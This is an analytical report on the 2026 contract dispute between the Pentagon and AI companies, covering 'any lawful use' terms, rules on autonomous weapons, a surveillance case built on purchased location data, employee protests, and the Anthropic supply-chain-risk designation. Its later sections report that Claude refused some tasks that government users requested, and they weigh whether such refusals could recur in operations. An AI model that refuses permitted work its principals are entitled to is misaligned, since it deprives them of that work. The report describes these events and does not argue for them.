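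An "any lawful use" clause takes away a supplier's contractual objection to lawful uses, but it does not by itself oblige the company to retrain a model that refuses or to switch off a filter. A company could accept the clause and still deliver a model that declines certain tasks.

President Trump addressed that gap on 5 June 2026 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. He told national-security agencies to ensure, by contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

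Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads Trump's order as a direction to drop AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The order's wording is narrower and concerns a company's capability to interfere with a system. A written promise that the company cannot enforce gives it no such capability, but a blocking filter under its control does. On a strict reading, then, OpenAI's control over its safety stack is harder to reconcile with the order than Anthropic's usage policy was, unless it is enough for the government to know about the filter and approve it.

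### Autonomous weapons and the law

No American statute or treaty in force bans autonomous weapons as such. The law of war still applies, so commanders have to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm whatever equipment they use. The American rules specific to autonomy are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a Department of Defense policy that the Pentagon can replace without asking Congress. Ashton Carter issued the first version in 2012 as deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and Kathleen Hicks approved the current one in the same post in January 2023.

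The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may do this by choosing where and when to release the weapon and what kinds of target it may attack, and no one has to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

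A fully autonomous weapon can therefore be lawful and comply with department policy. That policy, Directive 3000.09, may be about to change. Hegseth's January memorandum set up a Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". Hegseth did not mention the directive, but it fits that description. In June Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that this made a new version due by early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an attempt to legislate, but the panel's approval does not make the rules law.

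Definitions can also weaken a supplier's limits. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Under the directive, a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, even if software proposed the targets and the operator approved dozens of them an hour after barely looking at them. A ban on fully autonomous weapons therefore still allows a supplier's model to do much of the work of targeting, including the work language models do in the Maven Smart System.

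### The terms each company accepted

The evidence on the agreements is uneven. OpenAI published passages it chose, the court summarised Anthropic's policy, and Google's terms are known from press reports. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI accepted lawful use as the standard on classified networks, but little else about its agreement is public.

| Supplier | General permission | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Control of filters |
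|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its position in early 2026) | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance | Filter on Claude Gov only records, and Anthropic cannot see the results |
| OpenAI (February 2026, amended in March) | "All lawful purposes" | Not to direct them independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | OpenAI, by its own account |
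| Google (April 2026, as reported) | "Any lawful government purpose" | Some limiting language, but no veto | Some limiting language, but no veto | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| xAI | Lawful use | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified the exclusion of autonomous weapons by telling Michael that Claude could not yet do such work reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. The exclusion applied even to weapons that the law and department policy allowed.

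OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic broke down. It announced a similar red line against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language it quoted is weaker. Under that language, the model will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require human control of every such weapon, so the clause could allow uses that the red line rules out.

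OpenAI supplies its model only through the cloud, and argues that this prevents its use in fully autonomous weapons, which would need a copy on board. The restriction is an obstacle for a drone or missile that may lose its radio link, but less of one if the model picks targets in a data centre and sends them to weapons that are still in contact.

The company also said that later changes in law or policy would not loosen the contract, because it refers to the rules as they stood at signing. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence requiring rigorous testing cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023. The sentence on human control mentions "Department policy" with no date, so the Pentagon could argue that it means whatever policy is then in force. That would matter a great deal if the new directive required less human control. Clauses that OpenAI has not published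 may settle the point.

Some of OpenAI's other assurances are not contract terms. It said it was "confident" that its models could not power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, which is a prediction. It also reported that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. The added contract language that OpenAI quoted does not include this commitment. Cloud-only deployment and control of the safety stack are stronger assurances because OpenAI lists them as part of the agreement, though it quoted no clause for either.

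OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. The claim is probably right about technical controls, if they work as OpenAI describes, but Anthropic's wording on autonomous weapons was stricter.

Google's reported terms give the company less than either. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* describes guardrails that refer to human oversight and control. But both that article and Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* report that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". If the reports are complete, his description is fair, because Google has given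 up the power to enforce the limits. A company spokesperson said Google helps the government in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance, but this list describes what Google expects or prefers to do and does not bind the Pentagon.

### One case: purchased location data

Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and brokers sell the records. Suppose a Pentagon security office buys a year of these records for an American city. It asks a model to find the phones that came close to a naval base, work out where their owners live and describe their daily routines. The records identify devices rather than people, but it is easy to connect a phone to somebody if it is at the same address every night.

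The law gives the Pentagon considerable room to use location data that it buys. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. It did not rule on records that the government buys. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for purchased data. Its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search location data from American phones. The Pentagon's rules for intelligence work treat information as publicly available if any member of the public can buy it, though staff still need an authorised purpose for collecting it.

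Anthropic argued that such rules were not written with AI in mind. An office that bought a city's records once needed analysts to go through them, which limited how many people it could follow. A model removes much of that limit. Anthropic also feared that Claude might gather more about Americans than the user intended.

If xAI's terms require only that the use be lawful, the office can go ahead once its lawyers approve. Google's terms lead to much the same result. Google could object that using a whole city's records amounts to mass surveillance, but it has no veto over lawful decisions. If a filter blocked the work, the government could ask Google to adjust the filter.

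OpenAI's original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities", which were the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, an executive order on intelligence and the department's own directives. The office would have had a good chance of arguing successfully that this wording allowed its monitoring. It could say that its written purpose and list of sites constrained the monitoring, and that records on open sale were not private. The directives call for a defined foreign intelligence purpose, and a search for foreign spies near the base might count as one.

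The Intercept (2026) reported widespread criticism of such vagueness, and on 2 March OpenAI published two additions. One bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the other, the Pentagon accepts that this ban prohibits deliberate tracking, including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The office's plan fits that description almost exactly. The ban also covers tracking a single person, whereas Anthropic's applied to mass surveillance.

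The office might still argue that it was looking for foreign agents and followed Americans only by accident, so the surveillance was not deliberate. Most foreign students and tourists in the city would fall outside the ban, because "U.S. persons" usually means citizens and permanent residents. A determined lawyer could also argue that the first addition forbids only what the law already forbids, because it opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". The explicit mention of purchased data makes that reading difficult, since the law often allows the purchase.

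Anthropic's exclusion of mass surveillance applied regardless of what the law allowed, and a year of records on a whole city is mass surveillance in any ordinary sense. But the court's account of the policy gives no threshold, and a search for three suspects' phones would probably have been acceptable. If the office had analysed the whole city's records anyway, Claude might well have done the work, because a table of coordinates would not necessarily trigger a refusal. The monitoring software might have given the prompts a high risk score, but Anthropic would not have seen the score.

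## Employees, executives and their ties to the military

Anthropic's management chose the two uses it would not allow, whereas at Google in 2018 it was employees who demanded that the company give up military work it was already doing.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. KQED's *Google Employees Quit in Protest Over Military Artificial Intelligence Program* explained that Google's software helped drones tell people from objects. According to The Week's *Project Maven*, the company assured staff that the work was "specifically scoped to be for non-offensive purposes" and relied on open-source software that any of its cloud customers could use. But software that picks out people in drone video can help someone choose targets, whatever the contract's scope, and Maven later became a targeting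 system.

In March 2018, the news site Gizmodo revealed Google's work on Project Maven, an AI project for the US Defense Department. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reported that a staff petition asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy against building technology for war. More than 3,100 employees had signed by April and about 4,000 by mid-May, out of roughly 85,000 at Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to HotHardware's *Google Workers Resign Over Project Maven AI Designed For US Defense Department*. About a dozen employees were resigning, according to *Google worker rebellion against military project grows* (2018). About 400 academics and researchers published a letter supporting the employees.

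On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, said the company would not renew the contract. Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) quoted an email to the petition's signers, which said Google also would not "pursue similar DoD contracts". A week later Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, or for purposes contrary to international law and human rights. Google would still work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The employees got most of what they asked for in about four months.

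In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a $10 billion cloud contract much larger than Maven, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications. The Pentagon lost less than Google did, since Palantir took over Google's role in Maven.

### The end of the weapons pledges

OpenAI's usage policy once banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". In January 2024 the company removed the military ban without announcing it, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported. The new policy still banned using the service to harm people, for example by developing or using weapons. A spokesperson told Army Technology that OpenAI was already working with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the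 old policy allowed this.

The explanation is reasonable, because a ban on military use covers base hospitals as well as missiles, and a company that objects to missiles can ban them specifically. But the change also opened the military market to OpenAI, which signed its prototype agreement with the Pentagon seventeen months later.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which covered weapons, from its AI principles (Bloomberg Law, *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles*, 2025). The company argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in developing AI. Google now promises due diligence to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The privacy group EPIC called the new language vague (*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*,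 2025), and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights described its reference to human rights as almost meaningless (*Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments*, 2025).

Due diligence could in principle stop a bad contract, but employees can no longer point to a list and ask whether a particular contract is on it, as they could under the old principles. The new principles leave the answer to management's judgement. Neither company needed anyone's permission to make the change, because a published pledge, unlike a contract, has no other party who must agree to changes.

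### The protests of 2026

In late February 2026, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its two exclusions, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February, the day OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon. The total soon passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. It later approached 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

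More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. Workers at Amazon and Microsoft were among those who signed wider appeals to technology firms to limit or reject such contracts, HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* reported. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had still all agreed to lawful-use terms by early May, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

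On 9 March, more than 30 people from OpenAI and Google, including Dean, submitted a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness (Zeff, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*, 2026). They signed in their personal capacities (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers at Google*, 2026). The brief was an unusual act of support for a competitor, but it did not ask the signatories' own employers to change a contract.

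In April, news leaked that Google was about to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal, and a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number later reached about 1,000. Google kept the deal and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

OpenAI changed its February agreement with the Pentagon after employees objected and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. The chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and on 2 March the company published the two additions on domestic surveillance. The additions did not address autonomous weapons, and those who wanted OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon altogether did not succeed. Fortune (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy. It is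 hard to say how much of the change was due to staff, because customers were complaining at the same time.

### When employees have leverage

Giving up Maven cost Google little at the time. Press reports put the contract's initial value at about $9 million, in a year when Alphabet's revenue was about $137 billion. Leaked emails showed, however, that sales staff hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. But the size of the contract can't explain why Google held firm in 2026, because its prototype agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million, still tiny for a company with annual revenue above $400 billion.

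Refusing the Pentagon was riskier for Google by April 2026 than in 2018, because the government had since tried to shut Anthropic out of defence work for insisting on limits. Google's managers could tell staff that refusal carried serious legal and commercial risks, and that the Pentagon would simply use a competitor's model. They could have made the second argument in 2018 too, and Palantir's work on Maven proved it right, but it is more persuasive when several competitors have already signed.

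Engineers have also become easier to replace. In 2018 Google was competing hard for people who understood machine learning, and an unhappy researcher could find another job within days. Since then technology companies have laid off staff and begun to use AI for much of their programming. A former Google employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that these changes had weakened workers' influence, and that Google had made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the classified deal.

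The protest was also smaller. About one Alphabet employee in 20 signed the Maven petition, while the 1,000 signatures in 2026 amounted to roughly one in 190. These figures may understate some signers' influence, since companies still pay enormous sums for the few people able to lead the training of a frontier model. If a group of them left together, it would hurt more than several thousand signatures, but so far they have mostly signed letters and stayed.

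Publicity helps employees most when customers can act on it. People who dislike OpenAI's military work can easily switch to another chatbot, and some did. Google's deal two months later attracted less attention, and most of Google's income comes from advertising rather than chatbot subscriptions. Press reports and staff protests also preceded Microsoft's move against the Israeli intelligence unit. Employees have done best when a company was already embarrassed in public and could meet their demands without giving up much.

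### Companies and executives who want the work

Some firms face little of this conflict because they were built to serve the state. Palantir, founded in 2003, took early money from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture-capital arm. Palmer Luckey and several former Palantir employees founded Anduril in 2017 to make weapons and surveillance systems. People who object to military work seldom apply to such companies, so managers have less reason to fear an employee revolt when they sign a defence contract.

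These companies have also worked to change what the armed forces buy. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army, which planned to pay a contractor to develop a new intelligence system. A judge ruled that the Army had broken a 1994 law by not properly considering whether a commercial product would meet its needs. Palantir later won a large part of the work. The case is difficult for people who think suppliers should stay out of such decisions, because Palantir was right about the law despite its obvious interest in the outcome.

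On 13 June 2025 the U.S. Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. The Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) names them as Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, an adviser at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab who had led research at OpenAI. Three more executives joined in June 2026, one from the internet company Cloudflare, one from the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures and one formerly at Reddit, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026).

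The case for the unit is that the Army needs people who understand current technology and can advise it quickly. Generals who have never built a large software system may ask for something impossible, or pay for years of work on something they could already buy. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told DefenseScoop that the unit's first four members had helped place software developers with operational units and apply experience with self-driving cars to aerial and marine robots. He also said that soldiers respond differently to an adviser in uniform.

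Nearly two dozen people, including defence analysts, told Military.com about their enthusiasm for the idea and their worries about officers with a financial stake in companies that sell to the military. Army rules require members to stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests. Lawyers review each task, and the law bars members from helping to select vendors. Sankar, for instance, may not work on any AI programme as a reservist, but has advised on recruiting and managing talent.

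The rules work well against the most blatant danger, that an officer will steer a contract to their own company. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's prototype agreement three days after Weil was sworn in, but his commission is unlikely to have affected it, because a different office made the agreement after talks that must have started much earlier.

Influence over what the Army wants is harder to police. When the unit began, an Army spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that it would help with "broader conceptual things like talent management". A year later the Army credited the first members with influencing work on autonomous systems, counter-drone technology and investment in the defence industry. A reservist might persuade a general that every brigade needs more autonomous drones without choosing a vendor or mentioning a product. That advice would still benefit every company that sells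 software for drones, perhaps including the reservist's own. A careful legal review might catch this, but outsiders cannot check, because members disclose their finances on a confidential form.

### Officials with a stake in suppliers

People move between the Pentagon and its suppliers in both directions. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Defense Innovation Board from 2016 to 2020, which advises the defence secretary on technology. He sat on Alphabet's board for most of that time. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Michael Obadal worked at Anduril before becoming under secretary of the Army. Such people know how both sides work, which can prevent months of misunderstanding. They may also favour a former employer without meaning to, or be lenient with a future one.

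Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, was an executive at Uber and later an investor and adviser to start-ups. In his ethics agreement of March 2025 (Office of Government Ethics, 2025), he listed interests in more than 30 companies and investment firms, including the AI search company Perplexity. He promised to resign from his positions but could keep many of his holdings. He could also keep Perplexity shares he had not yet fully earned, unless the company used its right to buy them back for no more than he had paid.

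Michael also promised to stay out of any particular matter with a "direct and predictable effect" on these interests, unless he obtained a waiver or an exemption applied. This promise clearly covers a contract with Perplexity, but it is less clear how it applies to a dispute with one of Perplexity's competitors, or to a policy that makes the whole Pentagon buy more AI. The agreement dates from 2025 and does not show what he still owned when he negotiated with Anthropic a year later.

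Levinthal (2026) reported in *An Army Under Secretary Purchased Stock in a Major Defense Contractor* that Obadal bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX stock when the company went public in June 2026. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had won a $4.16 billion Space Force contract the month before. The Army replied that Obadal had used an online broker open to any member of the public, and SpaceX holds no contracts with the Army. The purchase is too small to suggest much of a motive. It is more useful as an example of disclosure, since the public knows about it only because senior officials have to report such trades.

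The defence secretary may not own shares in ten large contractors, according to ABC News (2026). The seven that ABC names, including Lockheed Martin and Boeing, are all established weapons-makers or shipbuilders. The ban does little to prevent conflicts of interest in AI if it leaves out the companies that supply the models and the software around them.

Members of Congress, who set the Pentagon's budget, may trade shares in its suppliers if they disclose the trades. Representative Lisa McClain, a member of the House Republican leadership, reported in a *Periodic Transaction Report* that her husband had bought between $100,001 and $250,000 of xAI stock on 15 December 2025. Shaw (2026) pointed out in *GOP Leader’s Family Buys xAI Stock Days Before Pentagon Integration* that the Pentagon announced a larger role for xAI days later. The timing looks bad but does not show that McClain or her husband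 knew about the announcement in advance.

In August 2026 four Democratic lawmakers asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether administration officials and their families had improperly influenced $3.2 billion in awards. The claim of improper influence remains an allegation. The lawmakers' *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) also mentions a proposal that the Senate Armed Services Committee considered. It would stop the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which finances companies important to defence, from buying shares in firms in which the president, cabinet members or their families hold a stake. The ban would remove one obvious conflict of interest, but it would not cover ordinary purchases of AI or the advice that executives give in uniform.

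## The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Emil Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began exchanging emails about contract terms on 4 December 2025. By then the company had been on bad terms with the Trump administration for most of a year, for reasons that had little to do with the armed forces. Amodei had called Stargate, an AI investment project that the president promoted, "chaotic". Anthropic had hired several officials from the Biden administration and lobbied against a bill to stop states from regulating AI. In September the news site Semafor reported that the company's limits on surveillance had irritated the White House because they affected the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration service. In October David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning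 that it exaggerated the dangers of AI to obtain rules that would suit it.

The Pentagon was a satisfied customer while Anthropic's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans were in force. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of its lawsuits against the government, the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and Pentagon officials had called Claude "far and away the best [AI] model". In September 2025, when the two sides started to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic for the first time to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two bans.

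The political quarrel made a compromise harder to reach, but it does not explain the demand, because the Pentagon was pressing OpenAI, Google and xAI to accept the same terms.

### Claude and the capture of Maduro

In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The military used Claude in the operation through Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, which did not say what Claude did.

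An unnamed senior administration official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked someone at Palantir after the raid whether it had involved Claude. The official thought the question implied disapproval, because "people were shot". Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with its partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

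Michael later made a similar allegation under his own name, probably about the same incident. He said in a court declaration that an Anthropic executive had raised questions with one of the Pentagon's software vendors about Claude's use during an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence showing whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or about Claude's ability to do the job. Michael did not describe any attempt to stop that use, and the government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

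The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Anthropic's denial did not rule out a technical question, which could easily sound like a complaint coming from a company known for its scruples. Anthropic also could not see into the classified network, so it could only learn how the military used Claude by asking.

### The ultimatum and the refusal

By then both sides were arguing in public. In January Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars", and Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. In February Michael said that a company could not sell AI to the department and then stop it from doing "Department of War things".

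Unnamed officials told Axios that the Pentagon was ready to cut Anthropic off. They admitted that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, and one acknowledged that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for negotiations with the other three developers.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck's account to the court, which the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or that anyone had compromised it.

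He ended with an ultimatum that Anthropic agree to all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on priority for government orders, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

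Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He also called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. The threats do not fully contradict each other, because a government can depend heavily on something it does not trust, but Hegseth had not said at the meeting that he distrusted the product.

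### From the president's order to the removal order

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social, his social media platform, that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period.

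A little over an hour later Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which are large Pentagon contractors and each own at least a tenth of Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded in court that the sentence had no legal effect.

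Among civilian agencies, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed early the next week. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), issued that Friday, Anthropic complained that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had contacted it directly about the state of the talks. Anthropic promised to challenge any designation in court and told military contractors that a designation could affect only their work for the Pentagon.

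OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks that night. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) reported the agreement shortly after 10 p.m. in Washington. Sam Altman wrote that two of OpenAI's most important safety principles were a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. He said the Pentagon "agrees with these principles" and that they were in the contract.

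Tom's Hardware, a technology site, called these conditions "functionally identical" to the ones the Pentagon had just rejected. That overstates the similarity, because OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons applied only where existing law or policy required human control. OpenAI said it opposed the designation and had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic.

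Hours after OpenAI's announcement, the United States and Israel began attacking Iran.

Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a message that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies". The message reached the press on 4 March, and Amodei apologised for its tone the next day.

Talks continued even as the Pentagon prepared the formal papers:

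| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Michael completes a memorandum calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal determination that Anthropic is a supply-chain risk |
| 4 March, morning | Michael emails Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here" |
| 4 March, later | Anthropic receives Hegseth's letters announcing the designation |
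| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |

The Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all its systems and told contractors to stop using them in their work for the department. The order is dated 6 March in Anthropic's brief and 5 March in the district court's account. The Pentagon also cancelled its two-year agreement with the company, worth up to $200 million. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

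It is hard to see why Michael would seek a contract with a company he had just described as an unacceptable threat. Two explanations are more plausible than a sudden fear of sabotage. The district court concluded that the government wanted to punish Anthropic publicly and might then have quietly made a deal. The designation may also have been a bargaining threat that Hegseth felt he had to carry out after announcing it.

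### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's lawyers argued that the department could not be sure Claude would work when commanders were relying on it, and in September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit agreed. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that restrictions Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The question about the overseas operation had then left the department unsure "whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

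The best-known refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov. A usage policy cannot by itself make software refuse a request, but the company that writes the policy also trains the model. If Anthropic was willing to lose a contract over a rule, an officer could reasonably wonder whether the next version of Claude would follow that rule during an operation. Testing would reduce this worry but not remove it.

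The Pentagon also objected to having to interpret the exceptions. The administration official who spoke to Axios about the Maduro raid said there was a considerable grey area around both. For example, software that defends a base against a swarm of drones may have to choose targets faster than a person can approve them. That makes it autonomous, but it shoots mainly at machines, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would count it as lethal autonomous warfare. If the answer depended on a discussion with the company, officers would need one for each new system. Michael made the problem sound worse by claiming that they would have to telephone Anthropic for an exception, though Anthropic disputed that it wanted any role in approving operations.

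The Pentagon also had a more basic objection about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Voters elect the president, who commands the military, but they cannot remove Amodei. The objection gets stronger as the number of suppliers grows, because a department that accepted each company's exceptions would have to plan operations around several sets of rules. Anthropic replied that it wanted to exclude two broad kinds of use and had never objected to a particular operation.

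### Anthropic's case

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, and called partially autonomous ones, such as those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. Fully autonomous weapons, he said, might prove critical too.

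Developers cannot fully predict how a language model will respond to an unfamiliar situation. In an Axios report, an unnamed person familiar with the developers' negotiations asked whether a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behaviour was worth taking. The answer depends on the use. One bad mistake in a million answers would be a very good record for a chatbot, but an air-defence system with the same failure rate might one day fire on an airliner.

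Anthropic probably knew more about Claude's failures than the Pentagon did. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". The Pentagon could reply that it tests every weapon before use and would reject Claude for this work if it failed. Anthropic's argument therefore depends partly on whether the Pentagon would test carefully enough. Hegseth was telling officials at the time that moving too slowly was the greater risk.

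Amodei argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". Allowing such purchases may have been tolerable when nobody could do much with the data. Congress could change the rule but has not, and Anthropic did not want to supply AI for this kind of analysis in the meantime.

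The previous year's record also supported the company's position. The Pentagon had used Claude widely under both restrictions, and Amodei knew of no mission that they had obstructed. He repeatedly told officials that they were free to choose another supplier and that Anthropic would help them switch, an offer that is hard to reconcile with a plan to control the armed forces.

### Why they could not agree

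On 26 February Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said publicly that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. OpenAI got the same impression about surveillance from its own talks. If the Pentagon did not want to do either, it should have lost little by putting that in writing.

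The two sides disagreed partly because they meant different things by the same words. Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, whereas Amodei's main example was the analysis of purchased records, which is often legal. The Pentagon could therefore sincerely promise not to break the law and still do what Anthropic feared. Similarly, department policy allows a weapon that chooses its own targets after a commander launches it. Such a weapon has some human involvement, but Amodei would have called it fully autonomous.

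The Pentagon's plans could also change during the life of a contract. It might have no plans for autonomous weapons run by Claude one year but want them urgently two years later, especially if China had them. Anthropic worried about the same possibility. It could not see how the military used Claude, so a written promise was its only protection against such use.

By February, neither side could easily give way. Hegseth had ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, and an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged OpenAI and Google to ask for their own. Amodei had told the public and Anthropic's employees that the two limits were matters of conscience.

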